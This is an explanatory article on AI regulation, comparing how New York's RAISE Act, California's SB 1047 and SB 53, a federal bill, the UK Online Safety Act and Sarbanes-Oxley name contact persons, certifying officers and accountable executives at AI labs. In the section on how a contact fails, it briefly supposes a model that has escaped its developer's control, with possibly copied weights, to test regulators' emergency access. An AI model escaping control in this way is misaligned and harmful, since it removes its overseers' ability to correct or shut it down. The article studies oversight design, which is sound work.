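# Who answers to government inside an AI lab: contact persons, certifying officers and accountable executives

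## Why governments name a person when the company is already liable

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly bind companies, which publish the safety documents and pay any fines. Governments often also require the company to name a person who answers the regulator's questions, signs its forms, can stop an unlawful act, or can be penalized personally. Banks and exporters have worked under such rules for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models are now beginning to do so.

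The named person's duties vary widely between laws. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires large AI developers to give the state the names of a main contact and two substitutes from 1 January 2027. The main contact's stated job is "receiving inquiries". In California, the June 2024 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

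Both texts also made the company itself liable, so it is fair to ask what the name adds.

### What a name adds to a fine

The most obvious reason is speed. New York will give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, allows 15 days and sets the same 24-hour limit for emergencies, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. An official who receives such a report will have questions, and can get answers faster from a named person than through a general enquiries address.

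Officials also need to know who inside the company has, or can find, information such as test results and details of near misses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an official analysis of SB 1047, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that the companies have "weak obligations" to share what they know about risk. They also argued that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that custom-built corporate structures will not fix this.

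The size of the fines gives this argument about motive some force. New York's penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer counts as "large" above $500 million in annual revenue, so these penalties are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company in that class. The biggest labs would barely notice them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the cash of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $131 billion, and $3 million is about two thousandths of one percent of that. An executive who could go to prison for a false signature has a stronger personal reason to make sure the statement is true.

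Legislators could get some of the same effect by raising the company's fine. SB 1047 did this too, allowing penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power that went into the model, and 30% for repeat violations. Since the bill covered only models with more than $100 million of computing, the ceilings started at about $10 million and $30 million. The motive argument therefore shows that a government needs to name a person only if fines on the company fail to reach whoever made the decision. That is plausible, since shareholders bear the cost and the executive may have left by then, but the AI laws are too new to have tested it. Personal exposure may also make an officer cautious in useless ways, or turn a junior one into a scapegoat.

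The remaining reason to name a person is to make it easier to enforce the law against companies based abroad. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, a lawyer's critique of the act, argues that New York's attorney general would have no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. A person inside the country can accept legal papers and, if the law provides for it, appear in court. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, lists the chief executive and the president, at a San Francisco address, as agents for service, the people who accept such papers for the company. New York's contact rule does not solve the problem Eden describes, because a name and a telephone number abroad would satisfy it. SB 1047's drafters addressed a related problem by telling courts to disregard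 the separation between affiliated companies when it had been set up purposely and unreasonably to limit liability and would frustrate the recovery of penalties.

Not every legislature requires companies to name a person. SB 53 doesn't require a list of contacts, only that a developer's published report include a way for a person to communicate with the company. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that borrows most of the state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft leaves out the state disclosure filings, which is where New York's contacts appear.

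### Four things a named person can do

Laws give these people many titles, which are a poor guide to their duties. Sorting the people by function is easier.

- To receive is to take the government's questions and notices and pass them to whoever can deal with them. Someone with only this duty is a contact person.
- To certify is to sign a statement that the company complies, or that its report is true. The signer is a certifying officer.
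- To refuse is to stop something: a sale, a shipment, a training run, a release. A person with legal or delegated authority to do this is a gatekeeper.
- To answer personally is to face a penalty of one's own when things go wrong. An executive whom a regulator can penalise for failures in an area assigned to them is an accountable senior manager.

In a small restaurant, the owner takes the food inspector's calls, signs the hygiene form, sends back fish that smells wrong, and pays if a customer falls ill. A chain with two hundred branches might split up these jobs. A licensing clerk at head office takes the inspector's calls, a regional manager signs the forms, the chef on shift rejects the fish, and the law might hold the operations director to account.

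Sizeable companies normally split the work, but each split leaves a gap. The clerk has never seen the fish. The regional manager signs for kitchens visited twice a year. The chef can refuse a delivery but may be fired for refusing too many, and the director may learn of the problem from a newspaper. So a rule that names just one of these people gives the government only part of what an inspector gets from the owner of a small restaurant. A law can also deliberately combine functions. The perjury wording in SB 1047 would have made one officer both certify and be personally liable for a deliberate lie, but it would not have given that officer any new power to stop a release.

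### Who does what in a large AI lab

An AI lab that trains its own models has most of the same positions as any big company, plus a few specific to AI.

The chief executive runs the company and, subject to the board, usually has the last word on what it builds and sells. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, handles legal risk and often the correspondence with regulators. A compliance officer checks that staff follow the rules and reports breaches. Neither the lawyer nor the compliance officer needs to know how a model works, but the security chief needs to know something about it, because the job includes protecting the file that contains the trained model, one of the company's most valuable assets.

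The safety lead is in charge of assessing and limiting what a lab's models could do in dangerous hands, or on their own. At some labs, no single person fits that description. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a board committee on safety in 2024, its announcement listed separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These posts also change. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If a law had given a duty to OpenAI's "head of safety",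 a regulator might not have known in August whom to call.

Safety leads' power to stop a decision varies from lab to lab. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets up a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves or refuses relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy's governance section sets no personal penalty for the officer and no duty to certify anything to a government. The officer's authority can also change with the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

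At OpenAI the equivalent group only advises. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. A regulator who wanted someone able to refuse a release would have to look above the safety staff, to the leadership or that committee.

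OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors, and the company's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The committee seems to have real power. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) reports that it can require precautions, including halting a release, and that Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had used its authority to delay models. The campaign group is critical of OpenAI's restructuring but still calls this "limited evidence" of working oversight. One weakness is that the company's own leadership briefs the committee on safety tests, so the quality of its refusals depends on the quality of those briefings.

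Last, the compute lead is in charge of chips, data centres and training capacity. Few outsiders have heard of the job, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The compute lead can also probably say faster than anyone else how much computing a particular training run has used, and several laws depend on that number.

### Training compute, model weights and the 10^26 line

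A modern AI model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights. SB 1047 defined a weight as "a numerical parameter established through training" that helps determine how an input affects the model's output. Training begins with weights that produce nonsense. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Lawmakers worry so much about theft of the weights because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying for the training again.

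Every nudge takes additions and multiplications. The total number over the whole process is the training compute, which engineers count in operations (often written FLOP, for floating-point operations). California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster started at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at that maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so a real run on such a cluster would take longer.

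The states count the operations used for later modifications as well as for the original training run. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a model and another 2 × 10^25 on further training has exceeded the threshold, although neither step does so alone.

A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, including naming three contacts to New York. A hospital that buys access to another company's model is neither, however heavily it relies on the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that using, hosting or building on another company's model does not make a company a frontier developer. A start-up with $40 million in revenue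 that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a report on the model in both states but need not name anyone to New York. The federal draft would not cover it at all, because even an ordinary frontier developer must have more than $50 million in revenue under that draft.

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use the number of computing operations as a stand-in for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 version of SB 1047 as also covering any model with similar expected performance. By June the drafters had dropped that test and added the $100 million one. A developer can total operations and dollars far more easily than it can predict performance, but the simpler test misses a model that gets the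 same abilities from less computing.

### What the law is trying to control

The threshold determines which companies a law covers, but not what the law is supposed to control in those companies. There are at least five possibilities.

A government may regulate the company, as New York does by requiring a large developer to file its business names, offices and main owners. It may regulate the model, as SB 1047 would have done by requiring tests for hazardous capabilities and the means to shut a model down. It may regulate hardware. The same bill would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. It may regulate data. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post information about their training data,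 according to the law firm Metaverse Law. It may also regulate a public statement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, setting its own thresholds, and then comply with it.

Most of these laws are about more than one thing, which complicates a question that recurs below: does the role a government picks show what the law is really about? One might expect a law about chips to name the person who runs them, a law about models to name a technical or safety executive, and a law about disclosures to name whoever signs them.

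SB 1047 gives this guess mixed support. The bill was mostly about models, and it did name a technical officer. But it also accepted anyone more senior, so a chief executive with no technical background could have signed, which suggests that rank mattered at least as much as expertise. It required only "senior personnel", without a title, to carry out the safety plan. Its section on computing clusters, which was plainly about hardware, named no officer. New York's contact rule fits the guess even less well, since the contact can hold any job.

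Drafters may instead name the highest officer they think they can get, or copy what their regulator is used to. New York's filings go to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long dealt with officers who sign filings. If laws about chips, models and disclosures all turn out to name the same kind of officer, that would favor these simpler explanations.

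## The contact person on the regulator's file

New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that gives the contact's name last, after much information about who owns the company. From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. A developer therefore cannot lawfully run its models in the state without naming a contact, though the penalty for doing so is small.

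### What a developer files in New York

The statement goes to an office inside the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* created the office without naming it, and it is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, which gave developers a little over seven weeks to register.

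A developer gives its own name, every name it trades under, and the addresses of its head office and each office in New York. It also lists its owners. A private company lists everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more. A lab that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to, may therefore have no owners to list. Finally, the developer names the three contacts and says how to reach them.

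DIGIT can require additional information in the statement and prescribe its form, so it could probably demand each contact's job title or night-time telephone number without any change in the law. The act also lets the office make rules. In September Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Neither EconoTimes nor StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) mentioned a proposed rule on contacts when covering the rollout in November.

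Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Section 1428 does not define a material change. The departure of the main contact ought to count, since the office would then have the wrong person on file, but a company could argue that it doesn't because there are still two substitutes.

Under the New York State Senate's text, the main contact must receive inquiries about the act from the office or other government bodies. Section 1428 sets no deadline for an answer, and it does not require the contact to answer at all or to know anything about the models. The substitutes have no stated duty, although they are presumably there for when nobody can reach the main contact.

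The mention of other government bodies matters because two New York agencies will enforce the act. DIGIT handles registration and incident reports and can impose the daily fines for missing statements. The attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, announced on 17 November, will bring the lawsuits. A lawyer in that unit could call the contact directly, but would first have to get the number from DIGIT, because DIGIT's published list of registered developers leaves out contact information.

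That omission is sensible because a public number would draw many customer complaints, and fraudsters could call it posing as regulators and ask for test results. But it also means that a journalist or a worried employee cannot easily check whether the company has named someone useful. They might get the names through a public records request, since the act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law but does not mention disclosure statements. An official might still withhold the names on general privacy grounds.

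### Nearly the same clause in Illinois and Congress

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) copy the New York clause almost word for word. The Illinois details here come from the engrossed text, which incorporates the first chamber's amendments, and later amendments could have changed them.

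| | New York, section 1428 | Illinois SB 315, section 18 (engrossed) | FRONTIER bill, section 4(k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives the filing | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must file | Frontier developers with over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Same as New York | Frontier developers with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the previous 36 months |
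| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
| Contacts | Three; the main one receives inquiries | Same | Same |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later |
| Fine per day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, large developers would have to register and name their contacts from the start of 2027, but would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an independent audit until the start of 2028. For that first year, the agency would have named contacts but little to ask them about beyond incidents, release reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers must send every three months.

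The clause was missing from the June discussion draft in Congress. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a month later Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader package. The new bill included the filing, with its contacts. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In September, LegiScan showed no further action on the bill.

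The bill's money test would cover a different set of companies from the states' test. A lab with $30 million in revenue and $500 million in development spending each year would reach $90 million and $1.5 billion over 36 months, so it would have to give contacts to the Commerce Department but not to New York. A software group with $2 billion in yearly revenue would register with New York but not with the Commerce Department if it had spent $300 million on AI in three years and trained one model above 10^26 operations. If the aim is to know whom to call about a dangerous model, the federal test seems better, because a lab can build a very capable model long before it has many customers.

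### What a late filing costs, and who pays

A developer that files 45 days late owes $45,000 in New York, at $1,000 a day, and the same under the Illinois text. Under the federal bill it would owe $450,000.

A company just large enough to have to register in New York has $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in enough to cover the $45,000 fine in about 47 minutes. Even if it ignored the rule for a whole year, it would owe $365,000, or 0.07% of its revenue. The federal fine could hurt more, at least for companies near the bottom of the range. For a company with just over $50 million in revenue across three years, $450,000 is nearly 1% of that revenue. But the fine would still have little effect, because a company must also have spent $1 billion on AI development to fall under the rule, and $450,000 is 0.045% of that.

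The company pays the fine, and none of the texts penalizes the contact or the person who failed to send the form. In New York and Illinois, the agency imposes the fine itself, after notice and a hearing. Under the federal bill, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive incident reports, would have to sue for it.

A missing contact might also expose the company to bigger penalties. New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation applies when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires. Whether a registration statement is such a document is arguable, because section 1428 refers to filing it, not transmitting it. If it is, a first late filing of 45 days could cost up to $1,045,000. Illinois's text has the same pair of penalties. The federal bill has a much wider gap between its specific and general penalties.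 Section 4 sets a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so 45 days could cost up to $45 million. Courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one, so $450,000 is the likelier figure, but a cautious company lawyer would still consider the larger one.

The federal bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to enforce section 4. Since an unregistered developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model", a judge could in principle order the company to stop until it files. The threat of such an order would probably make a company file sooner than any of the fines would.

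Registered developers also pay for the regulator, which may well cost them more than the fines. New York divides the office's operating expenses among the large developers. In a hypothetical case where eight companies split a $4 million budget equally, each would owe $500,000 a year, more than a full year of daily fines. A developer that fails to register or pay also owes an amount equal to its unpaid assessment, so skipping registration doesn't save that money.

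### California waits for the company to write

California has no such file. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public page on SB 53 from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), does not mention named contacts. Cal OES runs a portal where developers can confidentially submit reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

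This gap may be smaller in practice than it looks. Large developers send in a summary every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, and an official with a question can reply to whoever sent the last one.

The difference matters when the company has not written to the state. Suppose someone outside the lab reports that a model has escaped its developer's control. An official in New York can look up three names, while one in California has to find the right person from old correspondence or call the front desk. New York's file is an easy precaution for such cases, but it works only if contacting those three people gets the official an answer.

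### How a contact fails

If DIGIT got such a tip on a Friday evening, it would want to know whether the model can still reach the internet, whether anyone has copied the weights, and who can shut the system down. Its call to the contact person could go wrong in at least four ways, even if everything in the filing is correct.

The contact may be too junior. A company can name a paralegal, and its lawyers have a motive to do so, since someone who knows very little cannot say anything damaging. But a junior employee whose job is to answer the phone may be more useful on a Friday evening than a chief executive on a plane. Rank matters less than whether the contact has permission to call someone senior at any hour.

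Section 1428 requires the "name" of a point of contact but does not state that it must be a human being, so a company could try listing "Regulatory Affairs" and a shared email address. DIGIT could presumably rule this out on its form. A shared mailbox remains in place when employees leave, but each person with access may assume that someone else has read a message.

European law allows the contact to be a mailbox rather than a named person. Article 11 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries such as hosting companies, social networks and marketplaces, requires every provider to designate a single point of contact for national authorities, the European Commission and the board of national regulators. The contact must work by electronic means, and the provider must publish the details, keep them up to date and state which languages it will accept. Article 12 requires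 a separate contact for users, who must be able to choose a means of communication that does not rely only on automated tools. The European approach therefore produces a public list of addresses instead of a private list of people, which suits large numbers of routine orders to remove content better than a single urgent question about a model. The possible fines are far higher, since member states must allow penalties of up to 6% of a provider's yearly worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act. On $500 million of turnover that is $30 million, although a regulator is unlikely to go near the maximum over an out-of-date address.

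The contact may have left the company. Listing three people gives some protection, but less if all three work on the same team and the company dissolves it. AI labs reorganise often, as OpenAI's changes to its safety staff last summer showed. A two-year renewal cycle is long for such companies, so the file's accuracy depends heavily on whether they treat a departure as a material change and tell the office. A developer that leaves an out-of-date number on file might owe $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information, but DIGIT would probably find out only when it tried to call. A test call every few months would fix most of this at almost no cost.

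Finally, a contact who is available, willing and senior may still lack the technical knowledge to answer the government's questions. A government affairs director can take the call at once and then spend the weekend looking for an engineer who knows the answer. None of the three clauses gives the contact a right to information from technical staff. The Illinois and federal texts require outside auditors to examine how a company empowers the senior personnel who carry out its safety framework, but those personnel need not be the listed contacts.

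Governments have the same trouble with their own appointees. According to StateScoop, a November report by an association of chief information officers found that at least 46 states have identified someone to direct their AI initiatives, but that many of these officials lack the staff, money and authority for the job. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September. A small office may struggle to judge the answers it gets when it calls the three numbers.

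### The British version, with a criminal penalty

Under section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a company by written notice. Under section 103, it can also require the company to name, in its reply, a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure that the company complies with the notice. This means someone with a significant role in deciding how the company manages the relevant activities, or in actually managing them, so a paralegal or a mailbox would not qualify.

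The named manager then risks prosecution. Section 109 makes it a crime for a company to ignore an information notice or to answer it with information it knows to be false. If the company commits one of these offences, section 110 makes the named manager guilty as well, unless the manager took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them.

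The British manager is responsible for the reply and can be punished over it, whereas New York's contact only receives the question. But the company names the British manager only when it replies to a particular demand, so an official with an urgent question on a Friday evening would find New York's list more useful. The British rule is clearly stronger for a formal demand that a company would prefer not to answer, and section 1428 contains nothing like it. A legislature could reasonably adopt both, since a standing contact costs the company almost nothing and the liability arises only when the regulator sends a formal notice.

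As Parliament passed it, the Act covers services where users share content, search services and pornography sites. It can apply to a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output, but mostly does not apply to one that only talks to a single user. Ofcom has used its information powers against at least one AI service. In November 2025 it fined the company Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images of people, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks and £5,000 for failing to respond to an information request.

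That case also points to a weakness in the British design. A company names its senior manager in its reply to the notice, so if it never replies, section 110 has no one to apply to. Prosecutors would then have to pursue the company itself or find an officer they can tie to the offence by other means. New York, by contrast, collects names before anything has gone wrong.

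## The officer who signs a certificate

New York's contact clause and its two near-copies require no certificate of compliance. Where a law does require one, the government can pursue an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate, as well as the company. The best-known example is American securities law, which since 2002 has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of publicly traded American companies to sign two certificates with every quarterly and annual report.

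Congress created both in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002 after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Some top executives had claimed not to know what their accountants were doing, and signing a certificate makes that claim harder to defend.

### Two certificates on one report

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | Chief executive and finance chief | Same |
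| What they state about the report | They have reviewed it, and to their knowledge it has no material falsehood or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly | It meets the securities law's requirements and presents the company's finances fairly |
| What they state about controls | They are responsible for them, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and certain frauds | Nothing |
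| Who enforces it | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in civil cases | Federal prosecutors |
| Penalty for a false certificate | Civil fines; a ban on serving as an officer or director | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if the signer knew; up to $5 million and 20 years if the falsehood was also wilful |

Controls are the procedures that get accurate information to the top of the company, such as rules on who may record a sale and who checks the entry. An officer who signs under section 302 takes responsibility for having set up these controls, so saying "nobody told me" comes close to admitting a failure to do so. Section 906 concerns only the report, and the crime depends on what the signer knew, so an officer who honestly signs a wrong report commits no offence under it. The two sections overlap slightly, because a wilful breach of the SEC's rules can also be a crime.

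In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue an officer who signs a false certificate, rejecting the argument that section 302 punishes only a failure to sign. The court also held that when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief may have to repay bonuses even if someone else committed the misconduct.

The finance chief of a large company cannot read every contract, so lower-level managers sign certificates that support the official ones, though neither section requires this. For example, a regional sales manager confirms in writing that no customer has a side letter promising a refund. The division's controller, its senior accountant, collects these statements and signs for the division, and the corporate controller does the same for the whole company. A disclosure committee, which the SEC recommended in 2002,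 reviews the draft report before the two top officers sign.

The chain brings problems to light, since a manager who would never volunteer a problem may still hesitate to sign a statement that there isn't one. It also gives the top officers evidence that they had grounds for believing the report. These two uses can conflict, because an officer who has forty signed forms has less reason to ask awkward questions.

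### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification. HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five people who had served as finance chief, and several of them testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had falsified the books without his knowledge and were blaming him in return for lighter sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham acquitted him on all 36 counts.

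Four years later, a state judge heard a shareholder lawsuit over the same fraud, without a jury and under the lower standard of proof in civil cases. He found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion. Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure why the criminal case failed. But the different outcomes suggest that these cases depend heavily on proving what the signer knew.

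The certificate had more effect one level down, on Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002. He testified that he refused to sign at first and that colleagues talked him into it. He was the officer who knew the numbers best, and the prospect of signing frightened him enough to make him hesitate. He pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and received 27 months in prison.

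### Did investors learn anything from the signatures?

Most of the direct evidence comes from an order issued shortly before the act. On 27 June 2002 the SEC told the top two officers of 947 companies, each with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that their latest reports were accurate or explain in writing why they could not. Most of these companies had to answer by 14 August. If investors learn something new from a sworn statement, share prices should move when it arrives.

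Researchers test this with an event study. They predict a share's return for the day from how it normally moves with the market, then subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the market rises 1% and a share that usually tracks it rises 1.4%, the "abnormal return" is 0.4%.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such response for companies that certified or for those that did not. They took this to mean that investors had already worked out whose accounts to trust. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found positive and statistically significant abnormal returns on the day a bank certified.

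Banks may be different. Their main assets are loans, and outsiders find it hard to tell good loans from bad ones, so a sworn statement from the head of a bank may be worth more than one from the head of a supermarket chain. This was Hirtle's own explanation, but it can't be the full one, because Chang, Chen, Liao and Mishra (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found a positive response among large companies in general.

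Timing probably matters too. Many of Hirtle's banks certified before the deadline and on different days, which let her separate the effect of certifying from other events that day. This is harder when most companies certify around one date. The S&P 500 rose about 4% on 14 August 2002. If part of that rise came from relief that so many executives had signed, an event study would subtract it as a general market movement and find no effect. But 42 banks is a small sample, and those that signed early chose to do so, perhaps because they had good news to share.

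Hirtle's result is more relevant to AI labs than the null one, since outsiders can't easily judge the safety of an unreleased model either. But a price rise only shows that investors believed the signers, and it is harder to establish whether reports became more honest. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the act companies manipulated earnings less through accounting entries and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to pull sales into the current quarter. The act changed many things at once, so the certificates may not have caused either change. But a lab whose officers had to certify a safety report might react similarly, by running fewer tests that could produce something awkward to report.

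### New York already asks for two signatures on cybersecurity

The Department of Financial Services, which houses New York's new AI office, has its own certificate. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500.17, requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses to submit a signed form by 15 April each year. Before an amendment in November 2023, the board chair or a single senior officer could sign. Now the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign.

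Requiring both signatures helps because a security chief knows whether the defences work but may not control the budget, while a chief executive controls the budget but may know little about the defences. It gives the security chief a strong reason to tell the chief executive about problems before April. The closest equivalent at a frontier lab would be a form signed by the chief executive and the safety lead.

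The form also gives signers an alternative to lying or refusing to sign when the firm has fallen short. They can certify that the firm "materially complied" with the regulation during the previous year, or they can acknowledge that it did not, list the sections it breached and say when it will fix them. A firm that certifies compliance must have enough documentation to demonstrate it and must keep the records for five years.

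So far the department has mostly punished firms, rather than the people who sign, for false certificates. In April 2021 National Securities Corporation, a brokerage, agreed to pay $3 million after the department found that it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password, and had therefore wrongly certified its compliance for 2019. The regulation creates no special crime for the signer. Because signers are rarely punished, they presumably take less care than they would under section 906, but it is also easier to get a signature from someone who isn't completely sure.

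DIGIT's parent department therefore already has a tested certificate form. It is unclear whether the office's powers over its own rules and forms allow it to demand a similar certificate from AI developers, and developers would probably challenge such a demand.

### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

California came closest to imposing such a certificate on AI labs with SB 1047, which moved through the legislature in 2024. Every version of the bill named the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" as the signer, but amendments changed the certificate's text, who would receive it, and what would happen if it was false.

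The earliest versions of SB 1047 would have required a yearly certification of compliance, submitted to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. The summary of that clause did not mention perjury, though the bill acknowledged that it would expand the crime's scope. By April, the clause itself included the words "under penalty of perjury" (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

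The June version provided for two sworn documents: the yearly certificate and one for developers that wanted a "limited duty exemption". A developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training began, why it believed the model would not have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The text did not specify who had to sign the exemption document.

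The exemption certificate was the odder of the two, because it concerned a model that did not exist yet. An AI developer would have had to swear to a forecast, whereas a finance chief certifies last quarter's results. Testing models for dangerous abilities also had, and still has, no standards as settled as the accounting rules that finance chiefs and auditors share. The drafters seem to have seen the difficulty. In June they replaced a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with one to provide "reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer that made a mistake in good faith would be treated as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

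Opponents focused on the risk of prison. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California and that the threat would drive developers out of the state. It gave the example of a fraudster who writes his own malicious code and uses AI only for the email that carries it. The group feared that the AI's developer might then face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford over a Mustang used in a bank robbery. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, circulated a letter with a similar warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

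Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed a claim about perjury among the four most significant false claims about the bill. The bill's defenders argued that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that failing to foresee a crime isn't one. They were right in the case of a fraudster who misuses a model, because an officer who certifies that the company has followed its safety protocol has not sworn that nobody will ever misuse the model. An ordinary phishing email also falls far short of $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

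The critics could have made a better argument from section 125 of California's Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. A technology chief who flatly certified compliance across a staff of thousands without checking might have been at legal risk. Such an officer could have protected themselves by checking or by qualifying the statement, both of which the state would have wanted. But a cautious lawyer would have noticed the risk, and it could have led officers to sign vaguer certificates.

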